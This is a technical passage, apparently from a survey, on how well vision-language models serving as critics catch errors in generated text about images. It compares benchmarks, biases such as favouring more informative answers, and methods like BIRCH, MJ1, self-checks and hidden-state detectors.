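These are the shares of errors in text answers that each critic missed:

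| Way of judging | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, overall score | 32% | 44% | 42% | 41% |
| One answer, score for each aspect | 28% | 28% | 25% | 33% |
| Two answers, overall choice | 13% | 16% | 23% | 14% |
| Two answers, choice for each aspect | 12% | 16% | 15% | 14% |
| One answer with a reference | 15% | 19% | 20% | 22% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro missed about a third of the errors when it gave an overall score, even though it had inserted them itself. Adding a general grading rubric to the overall scoring made all four critics worse, some only slightly, and Claude Opus 4.6 then missed 48% of the errors.

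Scoring each aspect separately, such as accuracy and completeness, may not make critics any better at recognising errors, even though more errors count as caught. Any change in the score for a relevant aspect counts as a catch, and a critic that gives several scores is more likely to change one of them by chance. Separate scoring also made scores change more often after harmless edits, by about as much as it increased catches.

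Critics missed far fewer errors when they chose between two answers than when they scored one. The two answers were identical except for the inserted error, so comparing them showed the critic where to look. A developer checking a new answer has no corrected copy to compare it with, so the miss rates from scoring one answer are probably a better guide to ordinary use.

Those rates apply to fairly subtle mistakes, because people had removed the obvious ones. A critic might miss fewer of a generator's ordinary errors, but it could miss more if it shares the expectation that caused the error, as with the four-eared rabbit.

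When scoring a single answer, the critics had the most trouble with two groups of errors. One, which Khan and colleagues call visual grounding, covers wrong objects, attributes and positions. The other covers mistakes about context or culture, such as replacing the oil lamps at a Diwali celebration with candles.

However, about a quarter of the visual grounding cases contain no false statement. In these, the altered answer leaves out an important detail or uses a vaguer word, such as "vehicle" for a Tesla. A critic that only checks whether each statement is true will accept these answers, so the high miss rate for visual grounding may partly reflect critics' usual difficulty with omissions.

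Khan and colleagues also varied how much the critics reasoned before giving a verdict. More reasoning helped the critics score single text answers, but they generally did better with a low or medium amount when choosing between two answers. The researchers had no access to the reasoning, so they couldn't find out why.

Some missed errors appear in the critic's written explanation. Khan and colleagues had another model check Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanations for any mention of a mistake. Counting those cases as caught improved the results only slightly, mostly in single-answer scoring. A developer could lower the score whenever the explanation mentions a mistake, but this would recover few of the missed errors because most of the explanations didn't mention one.

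### Differences between two pictures

Critics that compare a rendering with its source image also miss many errors. Liu and colleagues tested several on VC-RewardBench, their benchmark of 1,335 image pairs, where a language model matches each critic's list of differences with the expert-checked list. These are the F1 scores under strict matching:

| Critic | Charts | Tables | SVG drawings | All |
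|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-ERM | 0.399 | 0.564 | 0.283 | 0.421 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.385 | 0.481 | 0.333 | 0.406 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.337 | 0.464 | 0.293 | 0.378 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.301 | 0.393 | 0.285 | 0.327 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that became Visual-ERM | 0.033 | 0.070 | 0.061 | 0.053 |

Visual-ERM's small overall lead comes mainly from tables, and Gemini 3 Flash is ahead on drawings. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash are about a year old, so newer general-purpose models may well do better than Visual-ERM.

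An F1 score depends on both missed errors and false alarms, so the share of errors a critic missed can't be calculated from F1 alone. Visual-ERM missed about 58% of the labelled errors if its precision and recall were equal, and about 73% if it never raised a false alarm.

Some of these misses may come from how the annotators divided up the errors. For example, the three-dimensional chart's annotation lists the wrong bar heights twice, so a critic that mentions them once might match only one entry and be counted as missing the other. Double entries can't account for most of the gap between 0.42 and a perfect score unless they are very common.

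### Judging without looking

A critic may also miss an error because it bases its verdict on the text and makes little use of the image. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested this with VLMs that choose between two answers to a question about an image. A choice is correct if it agrees with people's preference. They ran each critic with and without the image, and called the difference in accuracy the *image reliance score*:

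$$\text{IRS} = \text{accuracy with the image} - \text{accuracy without the image}$$

They used two benchmarks, MLLM-as-a-Judge and VL-RewardBench:

| Critic | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with → without image | VL-RewardBench, with → without image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% → 65.5% | 61.1% → 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% → 64.9% | 56.3% → 53.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% → 62.5% | 59.5% → 55.4% |
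| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0% → 60.0% | 48.8% → 46.3% |

Removing the image never cost a critic more than about 4 points. It even helped LLaVA-1.6-34B slightly on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

Critics can do this well without the image because the text alone often shows which answer people preferred. Zou and colleagues call an answer more *informative* if it adds more to a minimal reply, such as explanations, context or examples. They had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, people preferred the answer it picked in about 68% of the pairs. A program that always chose the more informative answer would therefore have scored about 68%, slightly more than any of the eight critics in the paper scored with the image and a standard prompt.

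The critics seem to follow roughly this rule. *Informativeness bias* measures how much worse a critic does when the rule fails:

$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{more informative answer preferred}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{less informative answer preferred}}$$

The bias is the critic's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer, minus its accuracy on the other pairs. GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the second, a bias of 59.0 points. The bias was 52.9 points for Llama 3.2 Vision and 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

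One pair of answers in the paper responds to a question about the name of a park. The first correctly states that the image doesn't show the name. The second gives a name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. The critic chose the second, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the name couldn't be determined.

GPT-4o got only about a quarter of the pairs right when people preferred the less informative answer. If these pairs were simply too hard for it, it would have guessed and got about half right, so something else biased it towards the wrong answer.

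Length explains part of the bias, since informative answers tend to be longer. When Zou and colleagues used only pairs of nearly equal length, GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. Telling critics to ignore length would therefore probably leave most of the bias.

Removing the image increased the critics' bias by up to 18.6 points, so they were using it to reject some of the informative but wrong answers. Zou and colleagues' description of the critics as "nearly blind to images" is therefore too strong. The image reliance score is low partly because most of the pairs can be judged from the text. Wrong words in a single answer can't be marked from the text in this way, and on that task Kulakov and colleagues' critic lost most of its advantage without the image.

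The models in these experiments date from 2023 to 2025, so newer critics could be less biased. FOCUS tests newer critics, but its results don't settle this. The two answers in each pair contain nearly the same amount of detail, so a preference for detail would rarely affect the choice.

### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues' remedy, BIRCH, makes the critic check the answers against the image before it compares them:

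1. The critic corrects each answer using the image. If an answer mentions a "Boeing 747" and the picture shows only that it is an airliner, the critic writes "a commercial airliner" and notes that the exact model can't be confirmed.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one text, the *anchor*.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and chooses the better one.

The anchor should contain a corrected version of every detail in either answer, so an answer can win by being informative only if its details are right. Zou and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which the critic answers the question itself and uses that as the reference. These are the results for GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge:

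| Method | Overall accuracy | More informative answer preferred | Less informative answer preferred | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% | 48.9 |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% | 44.8 |

GPT-4o was too strict when it used its own answer as the reference, rejecting correct details that its answer hadn't mentioned. Having the critic write a caption first didn't help either (65.8% overall), because captions often leave out what the critic needs to check. BIRCH avoids both problems by starting from the answers.

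BIRCH improved all eight critics on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge. The stronger models gained most, probably because they are better at correcting the answers. In a test with one small VLM, BIRCH took 7.5 seconds per pair instead of 3.9, which seems acceptable for gains of this size.

The bias remains large. When people preferred the less informative answer, GPT-4o with BIRCH still chose wrongly more than half the time. The critic sometimes leaves a false claim in the anchor, and sometimes chooses the more detailed answer even when the anchor is accurate.

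### Describing the images first

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, start from a different explanation. They cite evidence that a VLM's attention to the image declines as it writes, so the image may have little influence by the time the critic reaches its verdict. Their critic therefore describes the images at the start and refers back to the descriptions later:

1. It describes what the images show.
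2. It lists the claims in each response.
3. It checks each claim against its descriptions.
4. It evaluates the responses on criteria such as accuracy and completeness.
5. It gives each response a score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

Multimodal RewardBench 2 has 4,000 pairs of responses with human preferences, divided equally between pictures generated from text, edited images, responses that mix text and pictures, and reasoning about images. On this benchmark, the five steps raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-30B, a VLM used without further training, from 62.4% to 66.2% on edited images and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning. Each test used 500 pairs, so the gain on reasoning is fewer than ten pairs and could be chance.

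Kumar and colleagues trained the model first on examples of such reasoning and then with GRPO. The reward is the sum of up to 0.2 for the correct format, 1 for choosing the right response, and 1 for consistency. To measure consistency, a program swaps the two responses and the matching labels in the first three steps, and the critic redoes the evaluation and the scores. It earns the point if it still prefers the same response in its new position. Before the researchers added the consistency reward, the critic chose the first response about twice as often as the second, although each was equally likely to be right. The consistency reward almost eliminated the difference.

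| Critic | Edited images | Reasoning about images | All four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, before training | 59.5% | 57.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 73.8% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.9% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| MJ1 | 78.1% | 76.4% | 77.0% |

An overall gain of 18.5 points is impressive for a model this small, but it's unclear how much comes from the five steps or the swaps. This is because the model was trained on 70,000 examples from similar tasks, and the paper doesn't report results for a version trained on them without either feature. Gemini 3 Pro is still ahead on reasoning about images, the task closest to checking a written answer.

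The consistency reward discourages a preference for one position, but not a preference for more informative responses. A critic that always chose the more informative response would still choose it after the two responses swapped positions, and would earn the full point. Only the reward for the right choice would discourage this, and only if the training data contains enough pairs in which the more informative response is wrong.

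MJ1 may also have the same weakness as methods that write a caption first. If the description leaves out the number of apples, it won't help the critic check the claim "five apples". BIRCH seems better suited to that problem because it starts from the claims that need checking.

Kumar and colleagues found that the images matter. They gave the untrained model the right images, images from another example, or a blank grey square. Accuracy was close to guessing with the wrong images and with the grey square. This effect is much larger than the one Zou and colleagues found, but half of the pairs were edited images, and a grey square hides the pictures that the critic is supposed to judge.

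### Failing to see and failing to use what was seen

BIRCH gives a rough idea of how many errors a critic could catch with the vision it already has. On pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3% when it corrected the answers before judging them, although it received the same image and answers in both set-ups. In about a fifth of those pairs, it could apparently see enough to choose correctly but didn't use that information under the standard prompt. Its remaining mistakes involve both errors it couldn't see and errors it saw but ignored.

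Visual-ERM's improvement is harder to interpret. Training raised its F1 from 0.05 to 0.42 without changing the model's size, so the untrained version could probably perceive some of the differences it failed to list. But the training could also have improved its perception of charts and tables.

A more direct test is to give the model a correct description of the image. *Lost in Perception* (2026) does this for physics and geometry problems that VLMs had answered incorrectly. With checked captions, the models solved a substantial fraction of these problems, which suggests that they had misread those images. They still failed on others because of faulty reasoning. The five models tested don't include the strongest ones. The same test would work for a critic. If the critic still accepts a wrong answer after reading a correct description, better vision won't solve the problem.

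*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 wrong answers from 24 newer models to questions that people answer intuitively from a picture. Perception accounts for 53% of the errors, and another 41% are failures to infer something that the picture implies but doesn't show. Abstract reasoning accounts for only 5%. The two most common specific causes are missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role (20%).

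Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples from the HSS benchmark, which the company built with Scale AI. One photograph shows horses pulling ploughs, and the question is whether the chains are bearing the plough's weight. The chains are taut, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered that they hang slack. If a generator wrote "the chains hang slack", any of these models would probably accept the claim when acting as a critic. Repeating the check wouldn't help, because each model made the same mistake on all three attempts.

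### What the strongest models still misperceive

Perception is still a common source of error in the best models, although they now get most simple questions right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, some with images. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer a question and its close variants correctly every time. The highest score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

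Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. A model that miscounts the mugs can keep reasoning from the wrong number. FOCUS similarly found mixed results from extra reasoning.

The 73% figure depends on the choice of questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed in four tries, and a different selection could change the share of visual errors.

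Even small error rates add up over a long answer. If a critic judged 97% of claims correctly and its mistakes were independent, it would judge all 11 claims in a typical answer correctly only about 72% of the time, though this is well above the 17% for LLaVA-1.5.

Counting remains especially difficult. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, with at least one correct answer in three tries on 65.6% of the questions. It also did best on the counting questions, but with only 27.5%, compared with 10.7% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark excludes questions that models already answered reliably, so its scores are a poor guide to how often models miscount in ordinary pictures.

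This selection helps explain an apparent contradiction with SHROOM-Visions, where miscounts were among the easiest errors for critics to find. A critic can easily reject "three people" when the picture shows two, but it may be unable to tell whether a crowded shelf holds 37 bottles or 39.

Tasks that require looking at many parts of an image in turn can be even harder. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 questions, including some about counting separate regions or connected shapes. GPT-5.5 answered 10.6% correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Newer models may do better, but this matters for critics because comparing two dense charts also requires checking many small regions one by one.

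GPT-6 Astra outscored people on two kinds of spatial question in *FlowBench* (2026). On questions about relative positions, such as which object is closer, the model answered 94.2% correctly and people answered 87.2%. On questions that depend on a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another one, the model scored 85.6% and people 71.3%. The comparison is approximate because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions. Still, a developer with limited time for human review would probably do better to use it on crowded counts and dense charts than on judgments of distance.

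## Correct content that critics flag as wrong

Suppose a generator makes 100 claims about some images, and 10 of them are wrong. A critic flags 8 of the 10 errors and only 9 of the 90 correct claims. Even so, 9 of its 17 flags are false alarms, so deleting every flagged claim would remove more correct claims than errors.

The result depends heavily on how often the generator makes mistakes. If $e$ is the share of claims that are wrong, $r$ is the critic's recall and $f$ is the share of correct claims that it flags, then

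$$\text{share of flags that are false alarms} = \frac{f(1-e)}{f(1-e) + re}$$

Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025), in *HalDec-Bench*, had people label about 104,000 sentences as correct or incorrect descriptions of an image. They found errors in 26.6% of the sentences by ShareGPT, an older captioning model, and 6.5% of those by GPT-5. The critic from the example, with $r = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, would do very differently on the two:

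| Wrong claims per 100 | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.6 (ShareGPT's rate) | 21.3 | 7.3 | 26% |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 53% |
| 6.5 (GPT-5's rate) | 5.2 | 9.4 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 93% |

If one claim in 100 is wrong, the critic must flag fewer than 1% of the correct claims for most of its flags to be right.

The table is also optimistic, because it assumes the critic works equally well on every generator. Saito and colleagues measured critics by AUROC, the chance that a critic gives a random correct sentence a higher score than a random wrong one (guessing would score 50%). GPT-5's AUROC was 85.4% on ShareGPT's sentences, 72.3% on GPT-4o's and 60.4% on Gemini 3 Pro's. Better generators make fewer mistakes, and their remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

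Test data with many errors can hide this problem. According to *SKstars at SHROOM*, 74.7% of the English training answers in SHROOM-Visions contain at least one marked error. A critic will probably have much higher precision on answers like these than on a strong generator's ordinary captions.

### Measured rates

Some of the clearest counts come from critics that compare text with documents instead of images. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested one on 6,921 claims, of which human annotators had marked 1,206 as unsupported. The critic caught 1,035 of these but also flagged 1,549 claims the annotators had not marked, so 60% of its flags were false alarms. Its AUROC was 88%, which shows that a critic can rank claims well even when most of its flags are wrong. Some of the false alarms may come from imperfect matching between the critic's claims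 and the annotators' spans.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), only 45% to 51% of the claims the critic flagged were real hallucinations. Not all of the rest were critic errors, since some claims matched a different source or another version of a guideline.

*ACT as Human* (2025) used VLMs as critics to check image labels so that people could correct the doubtful ones. The critics flagged correct labels amounting to about 5% to 15% of each dataset. That rate probably depends on how many labels the researchers budgeted for people to re-check.

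In the earlier comparison with VBackChecker, GPT-4o caught more wrong descriptions when it explained its verdicts, but it also rejected three times as many correct ones.

### Reactions to harmless changes

A good critic would treat the harmless changes in FOCUS, such as paraphrases, as equal to the originals, but Khan and colleagues found that critics rarely did. Averaged over the four critics, their results for text answers are:

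| Way of judging | Real errors missed | Harmless changes that affected the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, overall score | 40% | 54% |
| One answer, score for each aspect | 28% | 67% |
| Two answers, overall choice | 16% | 85% |
| One answer with a reference | 19% | 77% |

Methods that miss fewer errors also react more to harmless changes. Critics that had to choose between two equally good answers usually rated one as better. When GPT-5.4 scored each aspect separately, it missed fewer errors, but its scores changed after 72% of the harmless edits instead of 52%. Khan and colleagues suggest that such prompts make critics too sensitive to minor differences.

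A changed score isn't necessarily a false alarm, because Khan and colleagues don't report whether the scores went up or down, and some of the changes may be random. The results with a reference are easier to interpret because they show whether the altered answer gets full marks. The critics gave full marks to 17–26% of the correct paraphrases and 15–22% of the wrong versions. Most correct paraphrases therefore lost marks, and a less than perfect score was little help in telling whether an answer contained an error.

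### Words mistaken for objects

CHAIR, the program that compares the objects in a caption with the image's labels, has false alarms of its own. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, examined the 440 hallucinations that the official CHAIR script counted in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions for 500 photographs. They found that 127 came from misreading the caption:

- In 80 cases, the script counted the colour orange as the fruit.
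- In 44, it mistook another kind of word for an object. For example, it reduced "seated" to "seat", which it counts as a chair, and "tied" to "tie".
- Two were negations, such as "no dog", and one fitted none of these groups.

Many of the other 313 were doubtful too. Wang and Lai had Claude Opus 5.5 check each one against the image twice, and it judged the object absent both times in only 58 cases. In 114 cases the word meant something else, such as "vessel" in "vessel sink", which the script had counted as a boat. In 33 the object was in the picture but missing from the labels, and in 41 it was a borderline member of its category. The rest were unclear or got different verdicts in the two checks. Claude Opus 5.5 may have accepted some real hallucinations, so 58 could be too low, but CHAIR clearly overstates this generator's errors.

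The script counted 431 hallucinations for the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, and only 9 were misreadings. Its captions averaged 92 words, compared with 318 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and it seldom used "orange" as a colour. As in the calculation above, removing real errors left mostly false alarms. After Wang and Lai used their own critic to remove suspect objects from Qwen3-VL-8B's captions, the script still counted 137 hallucinations, of which 123 were misreadings.

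### Defects that the critic invents

A VLM critic can object to a correct answer for no good reason. *CaVe-VLM-CoT* (Rao, Raza and Ramachandram, 2026) describes a system that answers multiple-choice questions using retrieved texts, then has a 32-billion-parameter critic check each cited claim against those texts and the image. On 1,000 science questions, the critic's verdicts were right 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. Its main remaining failure was reporting a problem without being able to name the right answer, and these reports sometimes overrode correct answers.

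Critics sometimes flag correct content because of a fault in the software around them. Rao and colleagues' generator cites its evidence by number, so the critic must receive the same numbered list. If the two lists differ by even one entry, a valid citation can point to the wrong text, and the critic may flag the claim as fabricated.

More reasoning may not prevent such mistakes. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested how well VLMs list what they see. In one comparison on 20 screenshots, GPT-6.1's default reasoning setting added 16.3 false items per screen and didn't reduce the number of items it missed. Listing the differences between two pictures is a similar task, so a critic might also report more false differences when it reasons for longer.

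### True statements that the image doesn't prove

Ehsan and colleagues found that annotators of the SHROOM-Visions data had marked some correct content as hallucinations. They had marked some correct inferences about where a photograph was taken because nothing in the picture stated the location. They had also marked some correct general knowledge, and some correct details next to a wrong one. A critic trained on these labels learns to flag some true statements.

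Whether a critic is wrong to flag a true detail that isn't visible in the image depends on the task. If a museum wants its catalogue to describe only what is visible, the critic should flag "a street in Lyon" even if the street is in Lyon. If a user asked where the photograph was taken, the same flag is a false alarm.

Wrong labels can also make a critic look worse than it is. On POPE's original labels, the VLM InternVL2.5-78B seemed to answer "no" for 16.9% of the objects that were present. After Neuhaus and Hein corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases, the figure was 6.6%. Most of its apparent false alarms were therefore correct or debatable.

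A developer could try to protect true claims by flagging only claims that the image contradicts. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) suggests that this could let many fabrications through. In its system, a VLM describes a video frame without seeing the claim, and another model decides whether the description supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The system flags every claim that the description doesn't support. In 40 decisions, the critic never labelled a true claim as a contradiction, but it gave that label to only 4 of the 11 fabrications it caught. It labelled the other 7 "neutral", because a description of a frame without a car doesn't usually mention that there is no car. The test is very small, but this problem should affect any critic that relies on a description written beforehand.

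### Choosing a threshold

If a critic gives each claim a risk score, the developer can decide how high the score must be before the critic flags the claim. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, do this with labelled examples. Their critic estimates from the generator's attention whether an object it has just mentioned is in the image. They choose thresholds that keep 98%, 90% or 70% of the real objects in the labelled examples, and the generator rewrites whatever the critic flags. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions:

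| Real objects the threshold should keep | Mentioned objects that are hallucinated | Real objects in the image that the text covers |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 7.8% | 51.0% |
| 98% | 7.5% | 52.5% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 50.8% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 38.2% |

The threshold that almost never flags a real object fails to remove nearly all the hallucinations. The 90% setting seems the best compromise, because the 70% setting loses a quarter of the coverage.

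Changing the threshold only trades missed errors against false alarms, so it can't make up for a weak critic. When Yang and colleagues gave their critic only the generator's confidence and again aimed to keep 90% of the real objects, 8.5% of the mentioned objects were hallucinated, a higher rate than with no critic.

Thresholds also don't carry over well from one model to another. Wang and Lai's method asks the generator whether each object is in the image and uses its probability of answering "yes". Rejecting the riskiest 35% of mentions would require a threshold of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B. They avoid this problem by rejecting a fixed share of mentions, which needs no labels but produces many false alarms when errors are rare. If 5% of mentions are wrong and the critic rejects 20%, at least three quarters of the rejections are false alarms. Wang and Lai acknowledge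 that rejecting the same share removes more real objects when the generator hallucinates less, and they set the share separately for each model.

Saito and colleagues found that critics give higher scores to sentences near the beginning of a caption, whether or not those sentences are correct, even though the critics received each sentence separately. This may be because opening sentences tend to be more general. Correct details later in a caption are therefore more likely to fall below a single threshold.

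False alarms matter less when there is plenty of text to choose from. To clean training data, Saito and colleagues kept only the 20% of sentences that Llama 4 scored highest. This reduced the share of wrong sentences in GPT-4o's captions to 5.0%, even though Llama 4's AUROC on those captions was only 67.8%. The same filter would be unacceptable for an answer that someone is waiting to read, because it discards 80% of the text.

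### Listing what not to flag

Rao and colleagues' prompt instructs the critic not to count common-knowledge inferences, paraphrases of the question or partly supported claims as hallucinations. *HALP* (2026) similarly instructs GPT-4, which compares each answer with a correct one, to flag invented objects, contradictions and completely wrong information, but not accurate paraphrases.

The exception for partial support seems risky. A picture of three apples partly supports "five apples", so a critic that follows the instruction loosely could accept a miscount. Limiting the exception to paraphrases and common knowledge would be safer.

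It is unclear how much these lists help. Rao and colleagues' experiments removed whole stages of the system, so they don't isolate the effect of the list, and the critic still rejected correct answers with the list in its prompt. Khan and colleagues ran a roughly comparable test of critics with and without general rules for choosing between two answers. Claude Opus 4.6 ignored 21% of the harmless changes with the rules and 13% without them. For the other three critics, the difference was less than 2 percentage points.

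### Abstaining and checking again

A critic can also leave a claim undecided. The small critic in *OmniHallu* labels each claim as supported, unsupported or uncertain, and passes uncertain claims to a slower group of specialised models. Its training penalises overconfidence when those models disagree. The main drawback is the extra computation, but errors that the small critic confidently accepts can still get through, because confident verdicts skip the second stage.

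A critic's abstention helps only if the system handles it sensibly. In Rao and colleagues' system, the critic could reject the generator's answer and give "inconclusive" as its own. They suggest keeping the generator's answer in such cases, which would prevent many false rejections but also keep some wrong answers that the critic was right to doubt.

Another option is to flag something only when at least two critics agree, as Ehsan and colleagues' committee does. On their held-out data, 68% of the flagged characters were flagged by only one of the five critics. On average, 0.45 of the three annotators marked each of these characters, compared with 2.07 for characters that all five critics flagged. Dropping the single votes therefore removes many false alarms, but it also removes correct flags. By their counts, the share of the annotators' marks that the committee covers falls from about 55%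 to 30%. Many of the lost marks came from a single annotator, so they may be among the more debatable ones.

Averaging two critics' scores is less drastic than requiring two votes. Saito and colleagues combined Llama 4 with GPT-5-mini and raised the AUROC on GPT-4o's captions to 73.9%, 4.2 points above the better of the two. The gain was only 1.7 points on Gemini 3 Pro's captions, and the combination did slightly worse than GPT-5-mini alone on Llama 4's own captions.

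A second critic can also appear better because it flags more items. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, a check by another model caught 14 of GPT-6.1's 23 errors, while a check by GPT-6.1 itself caught 4, but the other model also set aside more items. When each check accepted 93.1% of the items, the other model caught 9 errors and GPT-6.1 caught 6.

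## Whether the critic should be a different model

The easiest critic to set up is the generator itself. In a *self-check*, the generator receives the image again, with its own output or a question about it. It may catch a mistake it has just made, because judging one object is easier than writing a caption. "Is there a bench?" needs only a yes or a no, while a caption requires the model to choose what to mention and how to put it. A fresh question can also leave out the text already written. If "a woman sitting in the park" made "on a bench" likely, those words should no longer influence the answer.

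### Asking about one object at a time

Wang and Lai measured how well this works in CLOSE, their method of asking the generator about each object it mentions. They showed the generator the image without the caption and counted a probability of "yes" below 0.5 as a denial.

| Generator and images | Its own hallucinated objects that it denied | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MSCOCO | 62% | 0.90 |
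| LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER | 58% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MSCOCO | 62% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, AMBER | 44% | 0.95 |

AUROC here measures how well the "yes" probability separates real objects from hallucinated ones, and guessing scores 0.5. Across these and two other models, the self-check answered "no" for only 1% to 9% of the real objects. The models had therefore written about many objects that they would label absent if asked.

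The figures for Qwen3-VL-8B on MSCOCO are uncertain because many of the hallucinations counted may not be real. A correct "no" about the "boat" in a vessel sink counts as a catch, and a correct "yes" about a cup that is present but unlabelled counts as a repeated error, so the 62% could be too high or too low.

Wang and Lai then repeated the questions with the caption included up to the point where the object appeared. AUROC fell by 0.006 to 0.027, and the share of hallucinated objects that got a "yes" rose by 5.8 to 9.5 percentage points. Only 14% to 24% of the hallucinations that had first got a "no" changed to "yes". The caption makes the model somewhat more likely to confirm a hallucination, but most of the benefit of a self-check seems to come from asking the question at all. Wang and Lai didn't change the text while the model was writing, so this doesn't directly test why it wrote the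 objects.

### Errors that the generator repeats

The model still answers "yes" for the remaining 38% to 56% of its hallucinations. The probabilities it assigns to these hallucinations overlap with those it assigns to real objects, so no threshold separates the two. Wang and Lai used the self-check alone to reject about half of the objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned. This left 17 of the original 422 hallucinations but also removed about a third of the real objects.

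Self-checks do much worse when checking an answer is as hard as finding it. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six open VLMs questions about medical images, such as questions about anatomy or which side of the body a finding is on. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context, with the image and the question. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Checking an answer such as "the left lung" requires nearly the same examination of the scan as answering the question.

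The models also judged their own and one another's wrong answers without being told which model wrote them. All six were more likely to accept their own, even after Jin and colleagues adjusted for how lenient each critic was and how convincing each generator's errors were. The odds of acceptance (the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting) were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high for a model's own errors. A critic that accepts half of another model's errors would accept about 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own.

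Hiding the proposed answer doesn't solve this. When the models answered the questions again from scratch, they gave the same wrong answer, or one compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. As with the captions, the main problem doesn't seem to be that the models are influenced by what they have already written.

Asking a narrower question helps more. If the model's second answer differs from its first, Jin and colleagues have it identify the smallest visible difference between them. A fresh copy of the model checks that detail in the image without seeing either answer, and what it sees determines whether the first answer stands. In an initial test, this check overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that the self-check had accepted, but also 12.1% of the correct ones. At those rates, it fixes more verdicts than it breaks only if over a third of the accepted answers are wrong. That was the case for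 these models on medical questions, but it rarely would be for a strong generator describing ordinary photographs. The full method, MirageCheck, accepted 14.6 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the best method that judged without seeing the proposed answer.

### Reading the generator's hidden states

CLOSE recovers some of the repeated errors from the generator's hidden states. It calculates four signals for each object word:

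- how much the word's hidden state changes when a plain grey image replaces the source image
- how unusual the state is compared with those of object words from other images
- how far the generator's state has drifted from the image's visual tokens since the caption began
- how undecided the generator was just before it wrote the word

A small change in the first signal, or a high value in any of the others, suggests a hallucination. Wang and Lai add up each object's ranks on the four signals, label the riskiest 12.5% as hallucinated and the safest half as real, and train a small classifier on these labels. Nobody has to annotate any images for this step. The final risk is

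$$r = 0.7\,R(1-p) + 0.3\,R(s)$$

where $p$ is the probability of "yes" in the self-check, $s$ is the classifier's score, and $R$ turns each value into a rank between 0 and 1 among the objects seen so far.

The classifier placed 68% to 82% of the repeated hallucinations among the riskiest 35% of mentions, but only 17% to 29% of the real objects that the self-check had accepted. In one AMBER caption, the self-check accepted a beer that was not in the image, and the combined score flagged it.

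The overall improvement is small, however. AUROC rose from 0.90–0.95 to 0.92–0.96. On 1,000 MSCOCO images, with the same number of rejections, the combination let through a total of 22 fewer hallucinations across four generators than the self-check alone. One of those generators, Qwen3-VL-8B, had produced 651 hallucinations by itself. On AMBER, the combination let through 8 fewer, which could be chance.

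Signals from inside a generator can also be misleading. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven detectors with a rule that uses only a word's position in the caption. Averaged over six VLMs, the rule had an AUROC of 0.80, and the best detector had 0.81. The rule works because hallucinations become more common towards the end of a caption. In Wang and Lai's data, hallucinations made up about 3% to 8% of the objects in the first third of a caption and 21% to 41% of those in the last third.

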